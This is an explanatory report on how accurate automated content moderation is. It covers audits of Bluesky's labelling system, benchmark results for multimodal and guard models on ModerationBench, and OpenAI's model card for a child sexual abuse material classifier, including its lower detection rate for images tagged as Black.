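The reported savings, however, come from a formula that counts the benefit of each caught mistake twice. In the test with GPT-4o mini, the model made 45 mistakes on about 300 videos, at a total cost of $42. The program sent 80 videos to human reviewers, which would cost about $48 at the researchers' assumed rate of about 60 cents per review. That is more than the cost of all the mistakes, yet Bachar and colleagues report that the cost fell to $22. If each benefit is counted once, review would pay for itself in this test only if a mistake cost more than about $1.30, instead of the 93 cents they assumed. A missed threat of violence would easily cost that much, but a misplaced advertisement might not.

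### One standard or several

A platform has good reasons to apply one standard when deciding whether each post stays up. Users can learn what the rules allow, and two people who post the same thing get the same result. Shared guidance may also help people agree. Annotators for *RTP-LX* (de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft-led dataset of toxic text in 28 languages, had detailed guidelines and a common statement of values to consult when in doubt. Their weighted kappa was 0.62, much higher than the agreement in DIVE, although the DIVE images were chosen to be contentious.

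High agreement of this kind shows that people can apply the standard consistently, but not that they think it is right. Labels reported separately for each group show whose judgments the standard overrules. On 56% of the Multi3Hate memes, any single worldwide verdict would overrule the majority in at least one of the five countries. Using each country's own majority would avoid that, but would still overrule minorities within each country.

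Removing everything that any group objects to would be worse. It would take down far more speech, and some objections should be rejected, such as a complaint that a gay couple's wedding photograph is offensive. Separate labels are better used to find consistent objections, like the one in the invented example. Policy staff can then decide whether to add the phrase to the rules, and if they don't, they will know which group they overruled.

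## Audits of a live platform: Bluesky

The audits described so far mostly tested models on posts that researchers had chosen or written. Bluesky, a social network similar to X with about 41 million users at the end of 2025, is one of the few platforms where auditors can also check a live system's decisions on ordinary posts.

Bluesky publishes two streams of data that anyone can record. The firehose carries every new post, and a second stream carries every label that Bluesky's moderation service applies, with the time of each decision. An auditor can match the two to see which posts Bluesky labelled, then check samples of labelled and unlabelled posts by hand.

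A labelled post usually stays on Bluesky. By default, the platform hides posts labelled "porn" or "rude", puts a warning on those labelled "graphic-media", and shows those labelled "nudity", but users can change these settings. In these audits, a "harmful" post is therefore one that should carry a label under Bluesky's policy, and some of these posts are artistic nudes that the platform allows.

### How fast and how accurate the labels are

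Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, collected the labels from 2025 and retrieved the posts to which about 10.7 million of them were applied. About a third of the post labels are missing from the analysis, often because the post no longer existed. "Porn" makes up 69% of the labels they analysed and "sexual" another 21%.

The label stream doesn't record whether a person or a program made each decision, so the researchers used delay as a clue. The median delay was 8.4 days for "rude" but only seconds for "porn" (7.1 in the paper's introduction, 5.5 in its detailed results). People could not have reviewed millions of posts within seconds, so the fast labels must be mostly automatic.

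Bluesky (2026) says in its *2025 Transparency Report* that it sends every image and video to Hive, a company that sells image classifiers, while people apply all the "rude", "intolerant" and "threat" labels. Chou, Naveed and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* that more than 80% of these labels were applied at least a day after the post.

A long delay suggests human review less strongly than a short delay suggests automation. Half of the takedowns came between 7.3 and 9.7 hours after posting, a narrow range for people reviewing individual cases. The roughly 210,000 posts taken down also included many duplicates, with only about 31,000 distinct posts. This pattern looks more like bulk removal of spam, although Singh and colleagues group takedowns with the labels that involve more human oversight.

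To measure precision, two of the researchers judged 1,000 labelled posts, about 111 for each of nine labels, and a third settled disagreements. A label counted as correct if they considered the post harmful in any way.

| Label | Median delay | Applied by people, according to Bluesky | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porn | 5.5 seconds | 1% | 100% |
| Sexual | 6.2 seconds | 3% | 86% |
| Nudity | 8.1 seconds | 18% | 94% |
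| Graphic media | 4.9 seconds | 3% | 80% |
| Self-harm | 10.2 seconds | 8% | 92% |
| Sexual art ("sexual-figurative") | 10.8 days | 0% | 95% |
| Threat | 10.8 days | 100% | 89% |
| Intolerant | 13.0 days | 100% | 67% |
| Rude | 8.4 days | 100% | 51% |

The figures for the sexual art label seem to conflict, but Singh and colleagues found an explanation in Bluesky's report for 2024. Moderators had mostly applied the label when artists appealed against an automatic one such as "porn".

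Overall precision was 0.837, but this figure weights "self-harm" and "porn" equally, and Bluesky uses "porn" about 700 times as often. Weighting each label by its actual frequency raises precision to about 0.95.

The low figure for "rude" may be unfair to Bluesky's moderators. Of the 112 "rude" posts in the sample, 109 were replies, and the researchers judged them without seeing the conversation. The moderators may have known whether an insult was aimed at a friend or a stranger, which the words alone don't always show. Across all labels, precision was 91% for original posts and 72% for replies.

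Some automatic labels are clearly wrong. Bluesky's system applied the "self-harm" label to posts sharing an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back, which people had posted to protest the erasure of slavery's history. Bluesky reversed about 207,000 post labels in 2025. For reversed "sexual" labels, the median time from posting to reversal was 3.4 days, so many authors had a wrong label on their post for most of the time people were likely to read it.

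### What Bluesky misses

Singh and colleagues looked for harmful posts that never received a label by judging 1,000 random posts from the firehose. They considered 27 harmful, and Bluesky had labelled six of them, so recall was 0.222.

Bluesky labeled six of the 27 posts, all automatically. Those six were among ten posts containing the kinds of harm that Bluesky looks for automatically. It labeled none of the other 17, which contained kinds of harm that it leaves to human moderators. Moderators mostly see what users report, so a rude reply that nobody reports will probably never get a label.

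Because these numbers are small, the 95% interval for the overall recall is wide, from about 0.11 to 0.41. The platform-wide totals allow a slightly better estimate. Bluesky labelled about 1% of all posts from March to December 2025, more than the 0.6% in the random sample. If about 95% of those labels were correct and another 2.1% of posts were harmful but unlabelled, as in the sample, recall would be about 0.3.

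Even that may understate how much Bluesky moderates. In October 2025, it began an experiment that makes toxic replies less visible. If it did this without adding a label, the audit would count those replies as missed. The audit would also count adult posts as missed if their authors had labelled them but Bluesky had not.

### Why harmful pictures get through

Singh and colleagues then examined why the automatic system missed some content. Hive scores each image on 128 visual classes, such as "very bloody" or "female underwear". A Bluesky program called Automod compares 16 of these scores with fixed thresholds. For instance, it adds the "self-harm" label if the self-harm score is at least 0.96. Bluesky published these rules in 2024 and may have changed them since.

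The researchers took 336 image posts with automatic labels and matched each one with the most similar unlabelled post from a search of 40 million. They ran both groups through Hive and the published rules. The rules flagged 311 of the 336 labelled posts, so they seem close to what Bluesky uses. They also flagged 47 of the unlabelled posts, so they aren't identical to it.

That left 289 lookalikes that neither Bluesky nor the published rules had flagged. Two annotators judged 36 of them harmful. The causes were:

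- Scores just under a threshold (22 posts). Hive gave the image a score of at least 0.55 on a class that Automod reads, but not enough to trigger the rule.
- No rule for the harm (14 posts). Hive gave a high score, at least 0.80, on a class that Automod ignores, such as cleavage or "general suggestive".

Lower thresholds would catch some of the first group, but the researchers examined scores only for the harmful posts, so it is unknown how many more harmless posts would be flagged. Some of the second group may reflect a policy choice, since Bluesky could reasonably decide that a photograph of a shirtless man needs no label.

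Neither cause explains most of what Bluesky missed in the random sample. Of the 21 missed posts, 17 contained rudeness, intolerance or other harms that no automatic rule covers. Better image thresholds could have caught at most four.

### Giving the posts to multimodal models

Majumdar and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the one behind the audit, tested whether multimodal models would do better. Their test set, ModerationBench, has about 4,000 posts in four samples:

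- Random: 1,000 posts from the firehose.
- Moderated: 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled, spread evenly over the nine labels.
- Near-moderated: 988 unlabelled posts that closely resemble moderated ones.
- Safe: 1,000 posts from verified institutions, including news organisations, universities and government bodies.

Members of the team labelled every post under Bluesky's policy. They judged 2.7% of the random posts harmful, 83.7% of the moderated ones, 34.6% of the near-moderated ones and none of the safe ones. Agreement was high overall (kappa 0.81), but on the random sample the two main labellers at first disagreed about 31 posts, more than the 27 they finally counted as harmful. Professional moderators might have settled many of those disagreements differently.

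The table gives precision, recall and F1, in that order, for models that received the fullest version of the policy. All four predate the leading models of December 2026.

| Precision / recall / F1 | Random | Moderated | Near-moderated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.55 / 0.67 / 0.60 | 0.88 / 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.80 / 0.87 / 0.83 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.42 / 0.67 / 0.52 | 0.87 / 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.75 / 0.88 / 0.81 |
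| Qwen3.5 (27B) | 0.44 / 0.62 / 0.52 | 0.88 / 0.96 / 0.92 | 0.72 / 0.84 / 0.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.31 / 0.58 / 0.41 | 0.87 / 0.98 / 0.92 | 0.72 / 0.86 / 0.79 |
| Bluesky's system | 1.00 / 0.12 / 0.22 | 0.83 / 1.00 / 0.91 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

Only the random sample allows a fair comparison with Bluesky. Bluesky flagged every post in the moderated sample and none in the near-moderated sample, so its recall had to be 1 on the first and 0 on the second. The models' score of 0.92 on moderated posts is only slightly above the 0.91 that flagging every post would achieve.

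None of the four models flagged any of the safe posts, but this was an easy test because the posts came from universities and news organisations, which rarely swear, joke about violence or post selfies in underwear. The models wrongly flagged 1% to 3% of the harmless random posts.

### What 27 harmful posts can show

If 27 of the 1,000 random posts are harmful, Gemini's recall of 0.67 means it found 18 and missed nine. Its precision of 0.55 means those 18 were 55% of the posts it flagged, so it flagged about 33, 15 of them wrongly.

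A different random sample could easily have given a different recall. For a proportion p measured on n posts, the Wilson 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

With 18 of 27 harmful posts caught, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 0.48 to 0.81. The 973 harmless posts don't narrow this interval, because recall depends only on the harmful ones. To measure a recall of 0.67 to within 5 percentage points, an auditor would need about 340 harmful posts, which means labelling about 12,600 randomly sampled posts.

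So the small differences in recall between the four models mean very little, but their lead over Bluesky's system is much too large to be chance. GPT-5.6 Terra raised more than twice as many false flags as Gemini, and that difference is fairly reliable because it is based on nearly a thousand harmless posts.

At a rate of 15 false flags per 1,000 posts, Gemini would have wrongly flagged about 21 million of the 1.41 billion posts that Bluesky's users wrote in 2025. Bluesky applied 16.5 million labels of all kinds that year. Bluesky's system finds far fewer harmful posts, but all of its flags in the random sample were correct. A platform could use Gemini to choose posts for human review, but letting it apply labels by itself would annoy many users.

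### Two recall figures for the same system

The table lists a recall of 0.12 for Bluesky's system on random posts, while Singh and colleagues reported 0.222. Both papers describe a sample of 1,000 random posts, of which 2.7% were harmful and Bluesky had labelled 0.6%, so the two recall figures should match.

The difference seems to come from 12 posts that Majumdar and colleagues left out when they scored the systems. An appendix to their paper gives the harmful share as 2.4%, and one of their results tables has Bluesky flagging 0.3% of posts. The published percentages fit 988 scored posts, of which 24 were harmful and Bluesky had labelled three. That gives a recall of 3/24, or 0.125. (The F1 of 0.22 in the table matches the other paper's recall only by coincidence.)

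The missing posts were probably videos. The *ModerationBench* download page lists video posts, but according to the paper's limitations section, the evaluation didn't cover video. Bluesky's system checks video by sending individual frames to Hive. Leaving out three harmful posts, all of which it had caught, nearly halved its recall.

On 24 harmful posts, Gemini found 16 and raised about 13 false flags, and the interval for its recall barely changes. If the three missing posts were videos and Gemini had missed them all, its recall would have been 16/27, or 0.59, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky. The models therefore still do better than Bluesky after the correction, but by a smaller margin than in the table.

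### More policy text or more examples

Majumdar and colleagues also varied how much of the policy the models received. The shortest version had a one-sentence definition of each label. Longer versions added Bluesky's community guidelines, detailed rules for each label, or both.

With definitions alone, the models flagged far more posts than the human labellers did. Detailed rules roughly halved the flagging rate and improved F1 by up to 25%. In RuleSafe-VL, by contrast, extra rules made little difference to whether models recognised that a post lacked the information needed for a verdict.

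Gemma and Qwen gave 95% to 96% of the random posts the same verdict with every version of the policy. But when a model raises only about 20 false flags, correcting ten of them noticeably raises its precision.

The rules that Bluesky's moderators use are private, so the researchers made their own detailed rules. For the automatic labels, they had Claude Sonnet turn Hive's documentation into policy points. For "rude", "intolerant" and "threat", they wrote short notes based partly on Bluesky's transparency report. Bluesky's public policy is much shorter than those of X, TikTok and Meta, and it allows pornography. Models might gain less from detailed rules on a platform whose public policy is nine times as long.

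The alternative was to show models past decisions. The researchers gave the models one-sentence definitions, ten posts for each label and ten safe posts. They chose the labelled posts at random, for being typical of their label, or for being most similar to the post under review.

Typical examples worked best. Gemini's F1 was 0.59, almost the same as with the full policy. Gemma's recall rose from 0.67 to 0.92, but its precision fell from 0.42 to 0.31. The examples most similar to the post being classified worked badly, with a false positive rate of 29% across ten models, compared with 14% for typical examples. This is probably because the prompt could include up to 90 flagged posts resembling that post and only ten safe ones, which would bias the model toward predicting a violation.

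Examples also cost much more. The table gives the price of labelling the whole of ModerationBench.

| | Full policy | Typical examples | Most similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $41 | $113 | $494 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $63 | $2,001 | $2,553 |

Examples in a prompt, such as pornographic ones, can also trigger a provider's own safety filter. Gemini refused 11.4% of the moderated posts when the prompt included examples, and at most 0.7% when it contained only instructions.

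With the full policy, Gemini cost about one cent per post. At that rate, checking every Bluesky post from 2025 would have cost about $14 million, though ordinary posts would be cheaper to check because they have fewer pictures than those in ModerationBench. Gemma, which a platform can run on its own hardware, processed about 49 posts with text and images per minute on what appears to have been a single high-end graphics processor. Bluesky averages about 2,700 posts per minute, so it would need around 55 of these processors, plus spare capacity for busy hours. A large company could afford that, but it would probably be a serious expense for Bluesky. With typical examples, Gemma processed only about ten posts per minute.

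### Where the models disagree

Gemma and Qwen usually chose the same label. On the moderated posts, their agreement beyond chance was 0.78 on a measure similar to kappa. The main disagreements were that Qwen often chose "porn" where Gemma chose "sexual" or "sexual-figurative", and often passed posts that Gemma labeled "rude".

The scores above don't reflect the first pattern because they count any harmful label as correct. Users would notice the pattern, since Bluesky hides content labeled "porn" by default but only puts a warning on content labeled "sexual".

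Some disagreements come from different readings of the policy. One post said that punching Nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie. Gemma labelled it a threat, citing the rule against promoting violence, while Qwen allowed it as a political opinion, citing the protection for provocative debate. Both models gave these reasons only after their verdicts.

Whenever models disagreed, two of the researchers judged which model had made the better decision. The two researchers agreed with each other only a little more often than expected by chance (kappa 0.27).

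### Guard models on ordinary posts

Llama Guard 4 did badly on the random posts. The table compares it and Shieldstral with general models from the same developers. Shieldstral, a newer guard model from Mistral, accepts any policy.

| Random posts | Share flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, its own categories | 11.5% | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | 7.5% | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
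| Llama 4 Scout (its base model) | 6.7% | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Shieldstral, Bluesky's policy | 34.2% | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (its base model) | 9.7% | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.35 |

Llama Guard scored 0.14 with its own categories, while its base model, Llama 4 Scout, scored 0.44 with Bluesky's policy. Part of that gap comes from the policy, because Llama Guard's categories weren't designed for Bluesky's rules. But Llama Guard reached only 0.24 when given those rules, and it often let through nudity and targeted insults that the rules cover. Majumdar and colleagues blame fine-tuning on a fixed list of harms, but Llama Guard is also much smaller than Llama 4 Scout, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole difference.

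Shieldstral has a different problem. The researchers asked it about ten kinds of harm separately and flagged a post if any score reached the default threshold of 0.5, so every harmless post had ten chances of being flagged by mistake. A higher threshold might have prevented many false flags, but they didn't test one.

### Hostile text and human review

Language models could add most to Bluesky's moderation of hostile text, since the platform's automatic labels cover almost none of it. Chou and colleagues tested seven models on text posts that Bluesky had labelled "rude", "intolerant" or "threat", along with unlabelled ones. The three open models, which were small enough to run on a good home computer, caught 81% to 97% of the harmful posts and correctly passed 91% to 100% of the harmless ones. The four commercial models did about as well, catching 72% to 98% of the harmful posts and passing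 93% to 99% of the harmless ones.

Those results probably overstate how well the models perform, because the researchers calculated them on posts where Bluesky and both of the researchers' annotators agreed, which leaves out borderline cases. The researchers also excluded replies, although 96% of the "rude" labels that Singh and colleagues analysed were on replies.

False flags would remain a problem even if the results carried over. Suppose 17 posts in 1,000 are hostile, as in the random sample. A model that passes 91% of harmless posts would wrongly flag about 88 of the other 983, and even one that passes 99% would wrongly flag about ten.

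A platform could limit the damage by using a model's decision only when the model assigns it a high probability. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested this on 3,689 ModerationBench posts from all four samples. System One models, named after a psychological term for fast, intuitive judgment, take text as input and return a choice with a probability instead of a written answer. They can't process images, so the researchers replaced each picture with a machine-written description.

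Jev, the better of the two models, had an F1 of 0.73 alone and 0.79 when it also saw the five most similar posts with their human labels. Its AUC rose from 0.89 to 0.94 with these examples. Laya, the other model, had an F1 of only 0.46 with examples, about what it would have scored by flagging every post. These F1 scores aren't comparable with those on random posts, because 30% of the combined posts were harmful.

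Similar examples helped Jev, although they had hurt the models in the earlier test. One likely reason is that Jev's examples were the nearest posts, whether safe or harmful, while the earlier prompts contained mostly flagged ones. The examples were also unusually informative in this collection because a university's announcement, for instance, tends to resemble other institutional posts, all of which were safe.

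With the examples, Jev reported a confidence of at least 0.8 for 72% of the posts, and 94% of those decisions were correct. The figures imply that it was right about only 67% of the rest, so its confidence was useful for choosing which posts needed human review. On ordinary traffic, however, a moderator that never flagged anything would be more than 94% accurate.

The number of uncertain posts could also overwhelm the reviewers. Ordinary posts are probably easier to classify than these, but if 28% of them were uncertain too, Jev would send reviewers more than a million Bluesky posts a day, compared with the about 27,000 reports a day that Bluesky's users submitted in 2025.

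## What developers publish about their own classifiers

Outside researchers could count Bluesky's mistakes because its label stream is public. Most platforms keep their posts, thresholds and decisions private. They may report high accuracy, but as Singh and colleagues point out, they calculate it on private data, so nobody else can check it. For many classifiers, the developer's own figures are therefore the only ones available.

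### Images that auditors can't hold

The law is a further obstacle to testing classifiers on child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Possessing it is a crime in most of the world, so a university can't collect and label a test set the way Qu and colleagues did for UnsafeBench.

Platforms look for this material with hash matching, which compares each upload with digital fingerprints of images that investigators have already identified. This method can't find new images, so platforms also use classifiers that estimate whether an unfamiliar image is abusive.

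Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five such classifiers on the market. Two of them, Thorn's Safer and Google's Content Safety API, account for the overwhelming majority of platforms' disclosed use. Customers have few alternatives and can't easily run their own tests, so a developer gains little by publishing its error rates and risks criticism or even legal liability.

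### OpenAI's child safety classifier

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released a new CSAM classifier with a model card, a developer's account of how it trained and tested a model and where the model does badly. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), this was the first model card for any CSAM classifier. ROOST makes free moderation tools, one of which supported the classifier at launch.

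The classifier has a much narrower task than the general multimodal models that platforms use with policy prompts. It takes only an image as input and estimates whether the image is CSAM, with a separate signal for whether it may be AI-generated. Its name in OpenAI's API, omni-moderation-csam-latest, suggests a link to the omni-moderation model, but the two may not have similar architectures.

A specialised classifier makes sense for detecting child sexual abuse material. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled samples can still outperform a model that reasons from a written policy. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US nonprofit that receives companies' reports of such material, gave OpenAI controlled access to data from past cases, which OpenAI used to both train and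 test this classifier. The test images may therefore resemble the training images more closely than a platform's uploads would.

OpenAI offers the classifier free, but only to organisations that it approves and that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. OpenAI also tells developers never to submit known CSAM. If that rule applies to approved organisations too, they can't test the classifier on a labelled set. They can review the images it flags, which gives its precision, but they can't easily measure its recall.

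### Precision on live traffic

In the model card, OpenAI (2026) distinguishes offline evaluation, which uses images set aside for testing, from online evaluation, which uses real uploads. ROOST reports that OpenAI explains in the card why precision can differ greatly between the two.

The base rate of abusive images alone can make a large difference to precision. Suppose a classifier catches 85% of abusive images and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Its precision would be 99.9% on a test set that is half abusive, but about 8% on a platform where one upload in 10,000 is abusive. Precision could be lower still if hash matching had already removed the known images.

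Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on images its users had uploaded, the new classifier would find about as many abusive images as OpenAI's existing tool with 48% fewer flags. It also reports that each flag was about twice as likely to be correct. The second figure follows from the first, because finding the same number of abusive images among 52% as many flags raises precision by a factor of 1/0.52, or about 1.9.

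The benefit to reviewers depends on how precise the old tool was. If 100 of every 1,000 images it flagged were abusive, the new classifier would raise precision from 10% to 19% and cut the number of harmless images in the queue from 900 to 420. If 400 were abusive, precision would rise from 40% to 77%, and the number of harmless images would fall from 600 to 120.

Finding the same number as before also doesn't show how many abusive images both tools miss. To measure that, someone would have to review images that neither tool flagged. At the invented error rates above, they would find about one abusive image for every 67,000 they reviewed.

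Three companies that tested the classifier early each reported a different measure:

- fal, which hosts image and video generators, said its reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. This is precision for the classifier's most confident decisions only.
- invideo AI, which makes a video generator, said one in four flagged cases led to a ban. That depends on the company's rules for banning users as well as on the classifier.
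- SafetyKit, which sells automated moderation, said the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This appears to be recall, but for one kind of content and with no false positive rate.

The results can't be averaged or ranked, and none of them includes recall for photographs. Two of the companies also mainly handle AI-generated media, so a social network might get quite different results.

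### Results by race and age

The most worrying figures in the card are the detection rates by race. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main signal correctly flagged about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. The classifier therefore missed abusive images tagged as Black 2.5 to 4 times as often as those tagged as other groups.

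This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A rate of 61.3% requires at least 31 images, with 19 flagged. Even with that few, the 95% interval would run from about 44% to 76%, below the rates for every other group. This calculation assumes that the images are independent, so the result would be much less certain if a few cases supplied most of the images tagged as Black.

Rodriguez and colleagues add that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, so the figures don't establish whether skin tone causes the misses. Lighting, image quality or the children's ages could also differ between the groups. Testing the classifier on images matched for those features would help show which of these differences explains the misses.

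A lower threshold might catch more of the missed images. But a family wrongly suspected because of an innocent photograph is also harmed, so an auditor would need the false positive rate for each group to judge whether lowering the threshold is fair.

Other classifiers may well have similar gaps. Safe Online's *Evaluating AI tools with ethics fairness and purpose in mind* reports that a University of Bristol team found existing tools frequently do worse for victims from under-represented backgrounds. The team considered a lack of diversity in the training images a key cause.

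The card reports other weaknesses too. According to ROOST, the classifier does less well on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI hasn't tested it on video. The results for still images may not carry over to platforms that check individual video frames.

### What the disclosure makes possible

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the card gives safety teams information they need to set thresholds and decide when a person should review a flag. It also gives researchers a specific problem to work on and OpenAI a figure against which to show improvement.

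Customers still can't use the card to choose between products. Rodriguez and colleagues note that other developers don't publish comparable cards, so nobody outside those companies can tell whether their classifiers have a smaller racial gap. Classifiers trained on other collections, such as the UK's Child Abuse Image Database, probably perform differently. The products' outputs also vary. Google's API, for instance, assigns each image a priority for review, according to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*.

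OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarking. An organisation that is legally allowed to hold the images could run every classifier on the same set and publish only the error counts. The set would also need many harmless images that are easy to mistake for abuse, such as family beach photographs, because otherwise a classifier that flags too much would score well. ROOST has started researching how accurate these tools are.

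The praise for the card comes partly from people with a stake in its success. Camille François, one of the article's five authors, works at ROOST, which launched its integration with OpenAI, and she had campaigned for such cards earlier in the year. These ties don't undermine the detection rates, which come from OpenAI's own card and are unflattering to the company, but they are a reason to want assessments from people unconnected to the launch.

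The number of reports to NCMEC can't replace an accuracy test. ROOST points out that reports may rise because more organisations have good tools, even if the amount of abuse stays the same.

### The 2024 omni-moderation announcement

OpenAI disclosed much less about images when it launched omni-moderation, which is built on GPT-4o. Its announcement, *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), listed six image categories covering violence, self-harm and sexual content but gave no accuracy figures for images. The category for sexual content involving minors still applied only to text, a gap that the new classifier partly fills.

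The announcement's main results concerned text. On an internal test in 40 languages, the new model scored 42% higher than its predecessor and improved in 98% of the languages. The chart used AUPRC, the area under a curve that plots precision against recall at every threshold. A perfect system scores 1, and random guessing scores about the base rate.

OpenAI highlighted a 6.4-fold improvement in Telugu, 5.6-fold in Bengali and 4.6-fold in Marathi. If these multiples refer to AUPRC, the old model can't have scored above 0.16 in Telugu, because the maximum score is 1. The large gains therefore partly reflect how bad the old model was. Outsiders couldn't rerun the test because it was internal.

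OpenAI also said the scores now better represented the probability of a violation, but gave no measure of the improvement. A customer can check this by collecting posts that score around 0.8 and counting how many break the relevant rule, but the result may differ for another customer's posts.

In June 2026, 20 months after the model's launch, OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) still gave the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) for text only. Scores from tests done for the original release ranged from 0.64 for threatening harassment to 0.95 for sexual content. The document didn't give the base rate for each category, so readers can't tell how much of that range comes from the model and how much from the test set.

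It is also unclear which data these scores come from. OpenAI links to a public test set released in 2022, but the table includes two "illicit" categories that OpenAI introduced in 2024. At least the scores for those two categories must come from other data or from new labels.

Any developer can use omni-moderation for free, so outsiders could at least test its image scores, as Giakoumoglou and colleagues did with synthetic images. The CSAM classifier comes with far more published information, but outsiders have much less opportunity to check it.

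OpenAI reported that the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard, a text model, scored an F1 of 0.83 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set and 0.79 on ToxicChat. Researchers can repeat these tests because anyone can download the model and both datasets are public.

### What regulators and oversight bodies ask for

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires some disclosure. Platforms must explain how they use automated tools and human oversight, and submit a statement of reasons for each moderation action to a public database. Their transparency reports must also include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation. The largest platforms must break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language.

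An error rate is hard to interpret unless the platform explains how it calculated the figure. Bluesky's 2025 data could support at least three:

| Possible "error rate" for Bluesky | Result |
|---|---|
| Post labels that Bluesky later reversed | About 1% |
| Labels that outside researchers judged wrong, weighted by how often Bluesky used each label | About 5% |
| Harmful posts in a random sample that had no label | 78% |

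The first figure comes from about 207,000 reversals among the 15.7 million post labels that Singh and colleagues recorded. It is the easiest to calculate, but it leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed or appealed. The last figure is the hardest to obtain because somebody has to judge posts that the system passed.

The public database doesn't solve this problem. Singh and colleagues cite studies that found that platforms' reporting was limited and lacked information about the moderated content. A researcher can count a post that software removed for hate speech, but can't judge whether the removal was correct if the record doesn't include the post. Statements about removals also leave out whatever a platform failed to remove.

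The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, took public comments in 2026 on the use of large language models in moderation. CyberWell, a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, submitted *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*. The group accepts that these models could review more content and give users better explanations, but questions whether they will recognise coded hatred. It describes an AI-generated Instagram video celebrating the Holocaust that used a juice box emoji to mean Jews, because "juice" sounds similar.

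CyberWell also asks whether models will enforce the rules consistently in comments, usernames and audio, and on accounts with large followings. Its submission reflects one group's priorities and focuses on hatred that platforms miss. Groups whose members often have harmless posts removed might ask the Board for different evidence.

An auditor could test the concern about large accounts fairly easily by giving the model identical posts with randomly chosen follower counts, much as Davidson varied the author's name and face. Follower count could plausibly affect a decision, since it was one of the fields in the sample input that Meta's researchers published. But the test would require the model and prompt that Meta actually uses, so Meta would have to run it or give an outside auditor access.
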